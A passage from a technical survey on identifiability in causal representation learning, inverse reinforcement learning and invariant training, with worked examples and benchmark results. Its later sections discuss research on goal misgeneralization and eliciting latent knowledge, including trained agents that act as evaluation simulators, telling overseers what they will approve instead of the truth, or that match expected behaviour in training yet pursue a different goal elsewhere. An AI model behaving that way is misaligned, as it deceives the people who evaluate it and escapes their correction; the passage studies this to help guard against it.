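Rotation preserves distances, so t₁ and t₂ are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Any process that draws pictures from s₁ and s₂ is equivalent to one that starts from t₁ and t₂, rotates them back and draws the same pictures. No amount of data from this environment can show which pair is the real one.

Suppose we add a second environment, where the variance of s₁ is 4 and s₂ is as before. The covariance of t₁ and t₂ is then 1.5, so if we assume that the hidden variables are independent in both environments, t₁ and t₂ can't be the hidden variables. The same assumption rules out every other rotation except those by multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the variables or flip their signs. If both variances had risen to 4, the second environment would not have ruled out any rotations.

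### The general impossibility results

One environment can be enough if the mixing is linear and the hidden variables are independent and not Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating mixed signals, relies on these conditions. A sum of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA searches for the combinations of the data that are furthest from Gaussian.

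When the mixing is nonlinear, finding independent components is no evidence of having found the true sources. This follows from a construction that Georges Darmois published in the 1950s. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights, and we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and percentile together still determine weight. But we could equally have started with weight and computed each person's height percentile among people of that weight. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that we could start with any smooth transformation of the data and find a second variable that is independent of it. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the construction produces independent components even when the true sources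 were dependent.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related result about disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as an object's position, changes only one of its coordinates. They showed that for any two or more independent factors z with a density, infinitely many one-to-one functions h give h(z) the same distribution as z while making every coordinate of h(z) depend on every coordinate of z. The same data could therefore have come from either z or h(z), and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

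The theorem covers arbitrary data, so it leaves open whether the inductive biases of real methods suit real images. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some runs learned useful representations, but the team found no reliable way to identify those runs without knowing the true factors.

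Causal variables are even harder to recover, because they influence one another. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative model that always fits a single dataset. Suppose exposure E and severity S = E + N are both hidden, where N is independent noise, and we observe only medical scans that depend on them. A model with hidden variables E and N, and no arrow between them, fits the scans equally well if its mixing function includes the causal link by first adding E and N to get S.

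### Three kinds of extra information

One remedy is an auxiliary variable, an observed label such as a time segment, a country or a patient's identity, that changes the distributions of the hidden variables but not the mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for hidden variables that are independent within each segment. The log density of an observation is a sum of terms for the hidden variables plus a term for how the mixing function stretches space. The stretching term is the same in every segment, so subtracting one segment's log density from another's removes it. This leaves linear equations in known functions of the hidden variables. With more segments than hidden variables, and enough variation between segments, the equations determine those functions up to a linear mixture, which linear ICA can then separate. If only the variances change, the method recovers only the square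 of each variable, so it might find how far a ball is from the centre but not on which side.

Paired views give more direct information. If two pictures show the same scene before and after a change to one hidden variable, a representation in which several coordinates change has probably mixed variables. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes methods that instead pair data from different instruments, such as a camera image and a sensor reading, and recover the factors that influence both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that before-and-after pairs are counterfactual data, which are hard to get. A clinic can scan one group of patients who took a drug and another group who did not, but it cannot scan the same patient at the same moment with and without the drug.

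Interventions on single hidden variables require only separate datasets, such as the two groups of patients, but they must be strong enough. An intervention is perfect if it cuts its target off from all of its causes, and soft if some of their influence remains. In the scan example, if a soft intervention changes only the variance of N, the data fit both the true model and the one without an arrow. A perfect intervention, which gives S a new distribution independent of E, rules out the model without an arrow. Under that model, N = S − E would have to be independent of E, but their covariance is now minus the variance of E.

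### One theorem in full

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, prove that perfect interventions are enough under these assumptions:

1. The mixing function f is the same in every environment. It is differentiable, and different hidden values always produce different observations.
2. The hidden variables follow a linear structural causal model without cycles, and their noise is Gaussian.
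3. Each intervention changes the equation of one hidden variable. It may shift the variable's mean or change its variance. Nobody needs to know which variable was the target, but we do need to know which dataset involved no intervention.
4. Every hidden variable is the target of at least one intervention.
5. All the interventions are perfect.

Under these conditions, any other model that meets the assumptions and produces the same data distributions has the same number of hidden variables, d. Its hidden variables Z̃ have the same distribution in each environment as

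PΛZ,

where Λ multiplies each true variable by a nonzero constant and P reorders them. The two models also have the same causal graph and the same intervention targets, apart from the reordering.

The proof compares each intervention dataset with the original one. Suppose E has variance 1, N has variance 1, and an intervention raises the variance of E to 4. For any scan, the log of the ratio of its probability density in the new dataset to its density in the original is

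3E²/8 − ln 2.

The mixing function has dropped out, as it did with time segments, and so has S, because its relation to E is unchanged. The ratio therefore depends on exposure alone, however complicated the scanner is. If a perfect intervention instead gives S a variance of 1, the log ratio is (S − E)²/2 − S²/2, which depends on both variables because the intervention removed the arrow between them. In general, Buchholz and colleagues start with the variables that have no causes and work down the graph.

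Most of the assumptions are hard to relax. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) notes that recovering the variables up to order and scale requires intervening on each of them at least once, so ten balls with two coordinates each would take at least 20 interventions. With soft interventions that do more than change the noise, Buchholz and colleagues can recover only which variables are upstream of which. If every intervention changes only the noise, any causal graph fits the data. They also give a counterexample showing that recovery can fail when the noise distribution is unrestricted. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow arbitrary smooth causal relations, but for more than two hidden variables they require two different perfect interventions on each variable and knowledge of which datasets share a target.

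The remaining ambiguity has practical consequences. Because the variables may be reordered, the method returns a variable without a name, and a person must work out that it represents exposure. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that we cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention because the scale is unknown. They also show that the ambiguity does not change a measure of how strongly one variable influences another, so comparisons between causal links are still meaningful.

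A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares the true model only with others that meet the same assumptions. If an intervention meant to change one variable also changed a second, a wrong model might fit the data, and the theorem would not rule it out.

### Environments that nobody designed

Natural differences between hospitals or countries rarely amount to perfect interventions on one variable at a time. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove a recovery result that doesn't require such interventions. Interventions may be soft or perfect and may change several variables at once. The result doesn't require knowing which variables they target or which environments share a target. The hidden variables can be mixed into the observed data by any sufficiently smooth, invertible function.

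The proof uses the curvature of the log density to find the direction of the arrows. Suppose each hidden variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. A variable with no effects appears in only one term of the log density, and that term is quadratic in the variable, so the log density's second derivative with respect to it is constant. A variable with nonlinear effects on others also appears in their terms, so the corresponding second derivative usually varies. Ng and colleagues use this difference to find a variable with no effects, identify its causes, set it aside and repeat with the rest. Earlier work used only second derivatives, which are the same in either causal direction, so it could not fully recover the graph.

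This takes at least 6n − 4 environments for n hidden variables in a chain, so three variables need 14 and ten need 56. Buchholz and colleagues' result would require four and 11, counting the environment without an intervention. The environments must also differ in enough independent ways. The noise must be Gaussian, although its variance may depend on a variable's causes. The causal relations cannot be linear in every environment, which excludes the toxin model, and no causal influences may cancel out exactly.

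Ng and colleagues recover the whole graph, but not always the separate variables. A recovered variable may still be mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. In a nonlinear version of the chain from exposure to severity to symptom, they recover exposure and severity without mixing. The symptom has no effects, so severity meets the condition trivially, and the recovered symptom may be mixed with severity. They found this pattern in simulations with three hidden variables.

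### From a theorem to a trained network

These theorems assume that a model reproduces the data distributions exactly, but trained networks only come close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied whether coming close is enough, for a family of models that includes image classifiers and language models. These models represent each input and each possible output as a vector and compute output probabilities from the products of those vectors. If two such models give identical probabilities and their vectors are varied enough, their internal representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation.

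Nielsen and colleagues prove that this guarantee can fail as soon as the probabilities differ slightly. They build two classifiers that arrange the same classes in different orders in their internal space, then lengthen the output vectors. Both classifiers become almost certain of the same labels, and the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero, while their input representations stay just as different. Only the tiny probabilities of wrong labels still distinguish the two arrangements. So two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero training loss and have very different representations. They also found this in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, so scale may help, but the identifiability theorem does not explain why.

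Buchholz and colleagues left open how many samples their method needs. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, write that even basic questions about sample size are poorly understood for linear models. They prove a finite-sample guarantee for noiseless linear mixing and interventions that hold several hidden variables constant at once. For 20 hidden variables, six such environments can be enough if each variable is held constant in a different set of three environments and there are also data without interventions at two different noise levels. The error in the estimated mixing is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

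Weak causal links are harder to find. The guarantee for the graph requires every link's coefficient to exceed a constant times d·√(log(pn)/n), where d is the number of hidden variables, p the number of observed dimensions and n the number of samples. With 10 hidden variables, 100 observed dimensions and 10,000 samples, d·√(log(pn)/n) is about 0.37. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) treats estimation from noisy samples as a separate problem, even when the causal graph and the intervention targets are known.

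Training must also find the right solution. Buchholz and colleagues train a network to tell each intervention dataset from the original, with a final layer that has the form of the log ratio described above. On computer-drawn pictures of five balls, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true coordinates, against 0.31 for a variational autoencoder, a standard method that ignores the interventions. With ten balls the correlation was 0.89, and the recovered graphs had about 11 errors for about 37 true links. The interventions in these tests all shifted the mean of the variable they targeted. Without shifts the variables are still identifiable in theory, but Buchholz and colleagues report that their algorithm often fails to find the best solution. The method also failed on real photographs from Gamella and colleagues' optical experiment, and Chen, Deng and colleagues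 (2025), in *CausalVerse*, found such methods hard to apply to complex simulated scenes.

Even a successful method may fail far from the training data. A Gaussian variable can take any value, so in theory the data identify the mixing function everywhere, and no situation is strictly outside the distribution. In practice, a Gaussian variable with variance 1 is more than six units from its mean only about twice in a billion samples. A training set of 10,000 pictures will almost certainly contain no examples that extreme, so the network's output there depends on its inductive bias.

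Finally, a later model may misuse the recovered variables. Suppose a method recovered exposure and the symptom perfectly from scans. A predictor of severity trained on those two variables with ERM would still rely mostly on the symptom, as in the toxin model, and would fail if somebody treated the symptom. A designer could see from the causal graph that the symptom should be left out, but ordinary training doesn't use the graph.

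The same is true of an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. An agent might receive the exact coordinates of every ball and earn a reward for pushing the red ball to the blue one. If the blue ball is in the same corner throughout training, a policy of pushing the red ball to that corner earns the same reward as a policy of pushing it to the blue ball. Having the right variables makes both policies easy to represent, but does not make training favor the one that follows the blue ball.

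## Theorems on what training can fix in an agent's goals and behaviour

An agent that pushes the red ball could have a perfect causal model of the scene and still have the corner as its goal. Some theorems show that an agent must learn how its environment works to do well under many changes of environment. Others show that this learning does not determine the agent's goal, or quantify how much several environments narrow it down.

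### Good behaviour under many shifts requires a causal model

The theorems on hidden variables show what a learner could recover from data. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead starts with a trained agent. It proves that any agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture and training method.

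In their setting, the agent observes some variables and makes a single decision, and a utility function scores the result. Regret is the expected utility the agent loses compared with an optimal policy. The shifts are random mixtures of local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by setting it to a constant. For almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal decisions under every mixture determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture, its decisions determine an approximate model. The errors in that model are roughly proportional to δ when δ is small, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

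The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a system labels patients ill or healthy without examining them and scores a point for each correct label. The better label is "ill" whenever the probability of illness is above 50%. Suppose exposure to a toxin makes 80% of people ill, and a mixture exposes each patient with probability q and otherwise makes the patient healthy. The probability of illness is then 0.8q, so an optimal system switches to "ill" when q passes 0.625. An observer who knows nothing about the toxin can find this point by varying q, then calculate the probability that an exposed patient becomes ill as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A similar procedure with exposure prevented gives the probability of illness without the toxin, and if the two probabilities differ, exposure affects illness.

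The 0.5 in this calculation comes from the utility function. If missing an illness were worse than a false alarm, so that "ill" was the better label above a 40% chance of illness, a switch at 0.625 would mean that the toxin makes only 64% of people ill. Richens and Everitt assume a known utility function that stays the same under every shift. They take the agent's goal as given and prove what the agent must know about its environment.

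"Learned" here means that the agent's decisions across all the shifts contain the same information as the causal model, so an observer could reconstruct one from the other. This does not imply that a network stores the model anywhere in a readable form.

The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the variables that utility depends on, such as diagnosis and classification. This excludes games and robotics, where actions change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, and Ceriscioli and Mohan proved a partial extension in 2025. The theorem also requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, which is far more than anyone could test. Agents that are robust to fewer shifts presumably have less complete causal knowledge.

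The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. For example, the chain and the fork both fit the toxin data, but they give different predictions of severity when someone sets the exposure by hand. No training method can guarantee good predictions in both cases from those data. What the data reveal about causes therefore limits how well a trained system can be guaranteed to behave.

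*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. It also proves that an agent that pursues only immediate reward can be optimal without learning how its actions change the environment. Good performance on a narrow task is therefore weak evidence of a world model.

### Predicting decisions in a new environment

Developers observe an agent in a few environments and want to know what it will do in others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far the agent's past behaviour determines this. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model and makes the decision with the highest expected utility under it. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, a condition they call grounding. The observer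 has unlimited data on those effects but cannot see the model.

An agent is weakly predictable under a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, meaning the decision is suboptimal under every internal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two possible decisions, the two conditions are the same.

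Their main example is a medical system that chooses between drugs A and B to maximize the share of patients who recover. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the system nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1. The system must then treat patients who also take another medicine that fixes their blood pressure at 1. In the table, the first number in each pair is the outcome with drug A and the second is the outcome with drug B, where 1 means recovery.

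| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | Model 1, pressure fixed at 1 | Model 2, pressure fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The two internal models agree on everything that happens in training, where both assign 0.6 to drug B and 0.4 to drug A. With blood pressure fixed at 1, the first model assigns 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B, so the system would choose B. The second assigns 0.8 to A and 0.4 to B, so the system would choose A. The system's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

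The models can differ only on types 2, 3 and 5. Types 1 and 4 already have a blood pressure of 1, so fixing it at 1 changes nothing for them, and their known outcomes contribute 0.2 to B's overall advantage. The other three types make up 60% of patients, and any outcome is possible for them. B's overall advantage therefore lies between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. These limits are exact, and the second model reaches the lower one.

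Bellot and colleagues' first theorem turns this reasoning into a general test. When the system has no information about individual patients, the observer can rule out drug A if and only if

P_B(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_A(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1,

where Z is blood pressure, z is the value at which the shift fixes it, Y is recovery, and P_A and P_B are the training probabilities under each drug. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so A remains possible. Suppose that patients with a blood pressure of 1 had been more common in training, still divided equally between types 1 and 4. The observer could have ruled out A once they made up more than two thirds of all patients. So the test succeeds when the new conditions were already common in training, and fails when they were rare.

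The second theorem covers agents grounded in several environments. Suppose the shift fixes both blood pressure and salt intake at 1, and in ordinary conditions each is 1 for half of the patients, independently of the other. Outcomes under the shift are then known only for the quarter of patients who already have both at 1. In a second environment, where everyone's salt intake is already fixed at 1, they are known for half of the patients. The observer can use the best bound for each drug from either environment, so adding environments never makes the prediction less precise and often makes it more precise.

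The third theorem is a negative result. If the agent learns that the causes of blood pressure have changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data were. B's advantage could be anything from −1 to 1, because the agent's model of the new conditions could be anything. Data on the new patients narrow this range somewhat. If 90% of an older population have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training, Bellot and colleagues show that B's advantage among those patients is at least about −0.55, but their upper bound is still 1.

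These are worst-case bounds over all possible models, so they don't show which model an agent probably has. They also depend on grounding. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the system's beliefs to differ from the true training probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower bound on B's advantage over A fell from −0.4 to −0.55, and the lower bound on A's advantage over B fell from −0.8 to −0.88. Assumptions about causal structure, such as that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, can narrow the bounds.

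### When the agent has a utility function of its own

So far the observer has known what the system is trying to maximize. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned its own concept of health, Y\*, which is correlated with the recorded outcome Y. They assume that whenever Y indicates recovery, Y\* does too with probability at least α. The lower bounds then become

- for B over A: α · P_B(Z = 1, Y = 1) − 1
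- for A over B: α · P_A(Z = 1, Y = 1) − 1

With α = 0.9, these are 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. With α = 0, both are −1, so the observer's data are useless.

Imperfect correlation accounts for only a small part of the loss. Even with α = 1, the first bound would be −0.6, compared with −0.4 for a known utility. When the utility is known, patients of type 1 count against drug A because they do not recover on it. The assumption limits Y\* only where Y indicates recovery, so these patients might still count as healthy under the Y\* that a system maximizes. To recover the −0.4 bound, the observer would have to know that Y\* and Y agree about failures as well as successes.

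### Two goals with the same optimal behaviour

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study the case in which the intended goal and a rival agree perfectly in training. They define goal-environment ambiguity, in which a training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. In the ball example, the environment is ambiguous between a reward for reaching the blue ball and a reward for reaching the corner as long as the ball stays in the corner.

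Their Lemma 1 has two conditions:

1. The training environment is ambiguous between the intended utility U and a rival Ũ, and in some new situation every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.
2. The training method may output any agent that is optimal for U on the training distributions.

The method may output an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. To prove this, take an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for U throughout training, so the method may output it. In the new situation, it competently pursues Ũ and performs very badly according to U.

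This follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it shows what the positive theorem leaves out. Friedl and colleagues observe that Richens and Everitt's result takes utility as fixed, and that Bellot and colleagues consider only proxies that stay correlated with the true utility under shifts. Their comment on Bellot and colleagues seems too strong, because the bounds above use the correlation only in training conditions, for patients whose blood pressure is already 1, and allow any relation between Y and Y\* elsewhere.

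Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. The problem is to train a system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot check. For example, an engineer might train a system to say whether code is correct. The developers want honest answers about all code, including code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The rival to honest reporting is predicting the engineer's verdict, and they call a system that does this an evaluation simulator.

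They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most likely to be true. Using the theorem on causal models, they prove that a capable enough agent with sufficient information is honest exactly when its answers are true. This suggests that rewarding true answers could train honesty, but the reward depends on what the evaluator believes is true.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the engineer always approves code with a certain bug, and 2% of the training examples contain it. An honest agent then scores 98% and the simulator 100%. The theorem covers only optimal agents, so a slightly suboptimal agent might still be honest.

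The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The honest agent and the simulator then give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward. If the training method does not favour one optimal agent over another, it may produce the simulator. Adding correctly labelled examples of the same kind would not change this. The developers would need correctly rewarded examples that this evaluator would get wrong, which would require a better evaluator. The theorem would also apply to that evaluator if it made mistakes outside training.

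The theorem relies on the premise of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The word "may" in the theorem's conclusion comes from this premise. The theorem gives no probability, and its conclusion would hold if only one training run in a thousand produced a simulator, or even if every run produced an honest agent, provided the developers had no way of knowing this in advance. The theorem does not apply to a method whose inductive bias is known to favour honesty.

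The paper's abstract omits the indifference condition and states that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The proof supports a narrower claim, that perfect feedback on the training distribution does not by itself guarantee honesty outside it.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour in several environments

Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Its theorems show which goals are consistent with an agent's observed behaviour in given environments. Infinitely many reward functions fit the behaviour observed in a single environment. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons for this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

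One kind of ambiguity is representational. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, like counting money in cents instead of dollars, never changes what the agent should do, and neither does adding the same amount to each reward. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. No experiment can remove these ambiguities, and apart from the constant reward they are harmless.

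The other reason is experimental, meaning the environment never makes the agent reveal a preference. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It might value only x, or it might also value square y a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Rearranging the walls distinguishes the two explanations. In one new maze, y is 4 steps away and x is 11, and the agent goes to y. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 20%, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x.

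Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any dynamics can measure an agent's rewards in a number of experiments that grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. The experimenter first pairs up the states and makes the agent choose within each pair, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, seven experiments find the best and seven more find the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. The value of α at which its choice changes gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven more experiments measure all the remaining rewards to within 0.01, for a total of 21.

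They concede that such control is unrealistic, so they also tested an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with various settings, and the best estimate from a single maze was still off by an average of more than 5 on its worst square. They also prove that choosing each new maze to rule out as many rewards as possible is close to the best strategy.

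Later theorems mostly assume agents that randomize, choosing better actions more often but not always. The frequencies show how much better one action is than another, so these agents reveal more than ones that always take the best action. But in a single environment, a family of changes called potential shaping still leaves behaviour the same. Take a robot that moves between a hall and a room and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Now change its reward as follows:

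- entering the room: −9
- each step spent staying in the room: +1
- returning to the hall: +10
- staying in the hall: no change

If the robot enters and returns at the next step, the changes add up to −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. The total is the same if it enters and stays forever, because the future points are also worth 10. No observer of this building could tell whether the robot has the original reward or the changed one. Suppose the original reward includes 1 point for each push on the door, and somebody locks the door so that pushing it leaves the robot in the hall. With the original reward, the robot mostly keeps pushing. With the changed one, it almost always stops, because each push loses 8 points with no later gain to make up for it.

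A second environment can therefore identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough for randomizing agents, and *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easily checked condition. Each environment has one unknown value per state, and both sets of values must imply the same reward for every state and action. With 10 states and 3 actions, that makes 30 linear equations in 20 unknowns. The observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, so the required rank in this example is 19.

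Developers could also apply this condition to training. If two training environments satisfy it, any two rewards with the same optimal policies in both differ only by a constant. For randomizing agents of this kind, those environments would leave no goal-environment ambiguity, at least among rewards defined on the same states and actions. A training method that did not favour one optimal agent over another could then do no harm by producing an agent that optimizes a rival reward of that sort.

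An observer's ability to recover a suitable reward depends on which environments it has, as well as how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments. Feedback from the first is enough to recover a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback from the second leaves a wider set of possible rewards, some of which fail in the first.

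Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm for choosing which of the available environments to collect an expert's demonstrations in. It cycles through all of them until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly collects demonstrations wherever they would add the most information. They prove that the loss from using the estimated reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how much the expert randomizes.

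### Ambiguities that remain

Some ambiguities about rewards remain however many demonstrations are observed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with fixed dynamics, observers can identify rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never occur under the optimal policy. Varying the dynamics can remove the ambiguity from shaping, but rewards for states that no available environment can reach are still unknown. In the example of the balls, these include every state with the blue ball outside the corner, so varying the friction of the floor or the weight of the balls would reveal nothing about them. Villin and colleagues' guarantee for environments outside the available set therefore includes an error that more data cannot remove.

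An exogenous variable changes over time in ways that depend on neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the environment. Examples include the weather and a stock market too large for one trader to move. Rolland and colleagues prove that if there is even one such variable, no number of experts can identify the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. For example, two agents that differ only in whether they value sunshine act the same when neither can influence the weather. Their behaviour would differ only if they later gained some influence over it, which they had in none of the observed environments.

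Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which an observer does not need the full reward, because any reward that fits two experts produces optimal behaviour in a particular third environment. For example, a preference about the weather does not change which behaviour is optimal in a third environment where the agent still cannot control the weather.

All these results assume that the agent optimizes one reward function everywhere. But an agent could be built like Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictor, which follows one rule near the training data and another elsewhere. It could then match the expert in every observed environment and pursue something else in a new one. One could still describe this agent as having a single reward that depends on the environment, but the part that applies to new environments would concern states that nobody had observed.

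## Controlled tests in which the true causes are known

Most of the theorems so far assume unlimited data and training that finds the best solution. Researchers test how the methods perform without these conditions by using data they have made themselves. They decide which features are spurious, or set the hidden variables directly, and then check what the method has learned. If the method fails, an unknown data-generating mechanism can't be the reason. Gamella and colleagues distinguish two remaining explanations: misspecification, where the data break one of the method's assumptions, and optimization failure, where the assumptions hold but training does not reach the solution the theorem describes. A success is less informative than a failure, because a method that works on simple, controlled data may still fail on messier data.

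### Coloured digits

The best-known test of this kind is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built to evaluate IRM. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, and changes it in three steps:

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the image red or green, so that the colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

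The digit's shape therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy everywhere. Colour does better than that in training and far worse in the test.

| Accuracy (%) | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 75 |

ERM does much worse than random guessing, which would get 50%, because it has learned a real pattern that the test environment reverses. In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right nearly twice as often (0.85 × 0.25 = 0.21 of all images, against 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.11). The best rule for the training data is therefore to always follow colour, which would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. The ERM network comes close to this. Its training accuracy is slightly above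 85%, so it has probably also memorized some of the flipped labels.

IRM came within about six points of the model that cannot see colour, using only two environments. This is good evidence that an invariance penalty can work on what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. Here, the colour rule beats the shape rule in training. Colored MNIST doesn't show whether IRM can choose between two rules that fit the training data equally well.

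The result is also fragile. As described earlier, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM when Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions. The failure was clearest when colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another coloured version of MNIST with two ways of dividing the training data into environments. IRM did no better than ERM with either, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. If shape alone gives perfect accuracy, there is little or no label noise, so a network that uses colour can avoid the IRMv1 penalty by bringing its training error close to zero. The 25% label noise in the original test probably helps IRM by making such a low error harder to reach.

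### Planted shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, ran a broader test of IRM on text. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They left that model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. They created spurious correlations in three ways:

- **Label-generated:** they inserted a word associated with a label throughout the text. It matched the true label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other.
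- **Confounding:** a hidden coin toss influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported the coin 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection:** they inserted nothing, but kept texts selectively, so that an existing feature agreed with the label in 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

In the test data they completely reversed each shortcut. The table gives the test accuracy of ERM, followed by that of IRM.

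| Shortcut | Book reviews (helpful or not) | News (four topics) | Film plots (thriller or romance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine cases. On held-out data where the shortcut still worked, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM because it had given up a useful feature. IRM did no better than ERM when the shortcut was equally strong in both training environments, because there was no difference between them from which to detect it. Even a small difference in the shortcut's strength helped, and larger differences usually helped more.

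IRM was less effective at removing reliance on shortcuts that carry meaning of their own. In one experiment, classifiers were trained on real biographies to distinguish between two professions. In one training environment, 99% of the people had the gender typical of their profession, and in the other 80% did. The test data reversed the association. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, however, it rose from 8% to only 47%. That is still below chance, so the classifier was probably still using gender.

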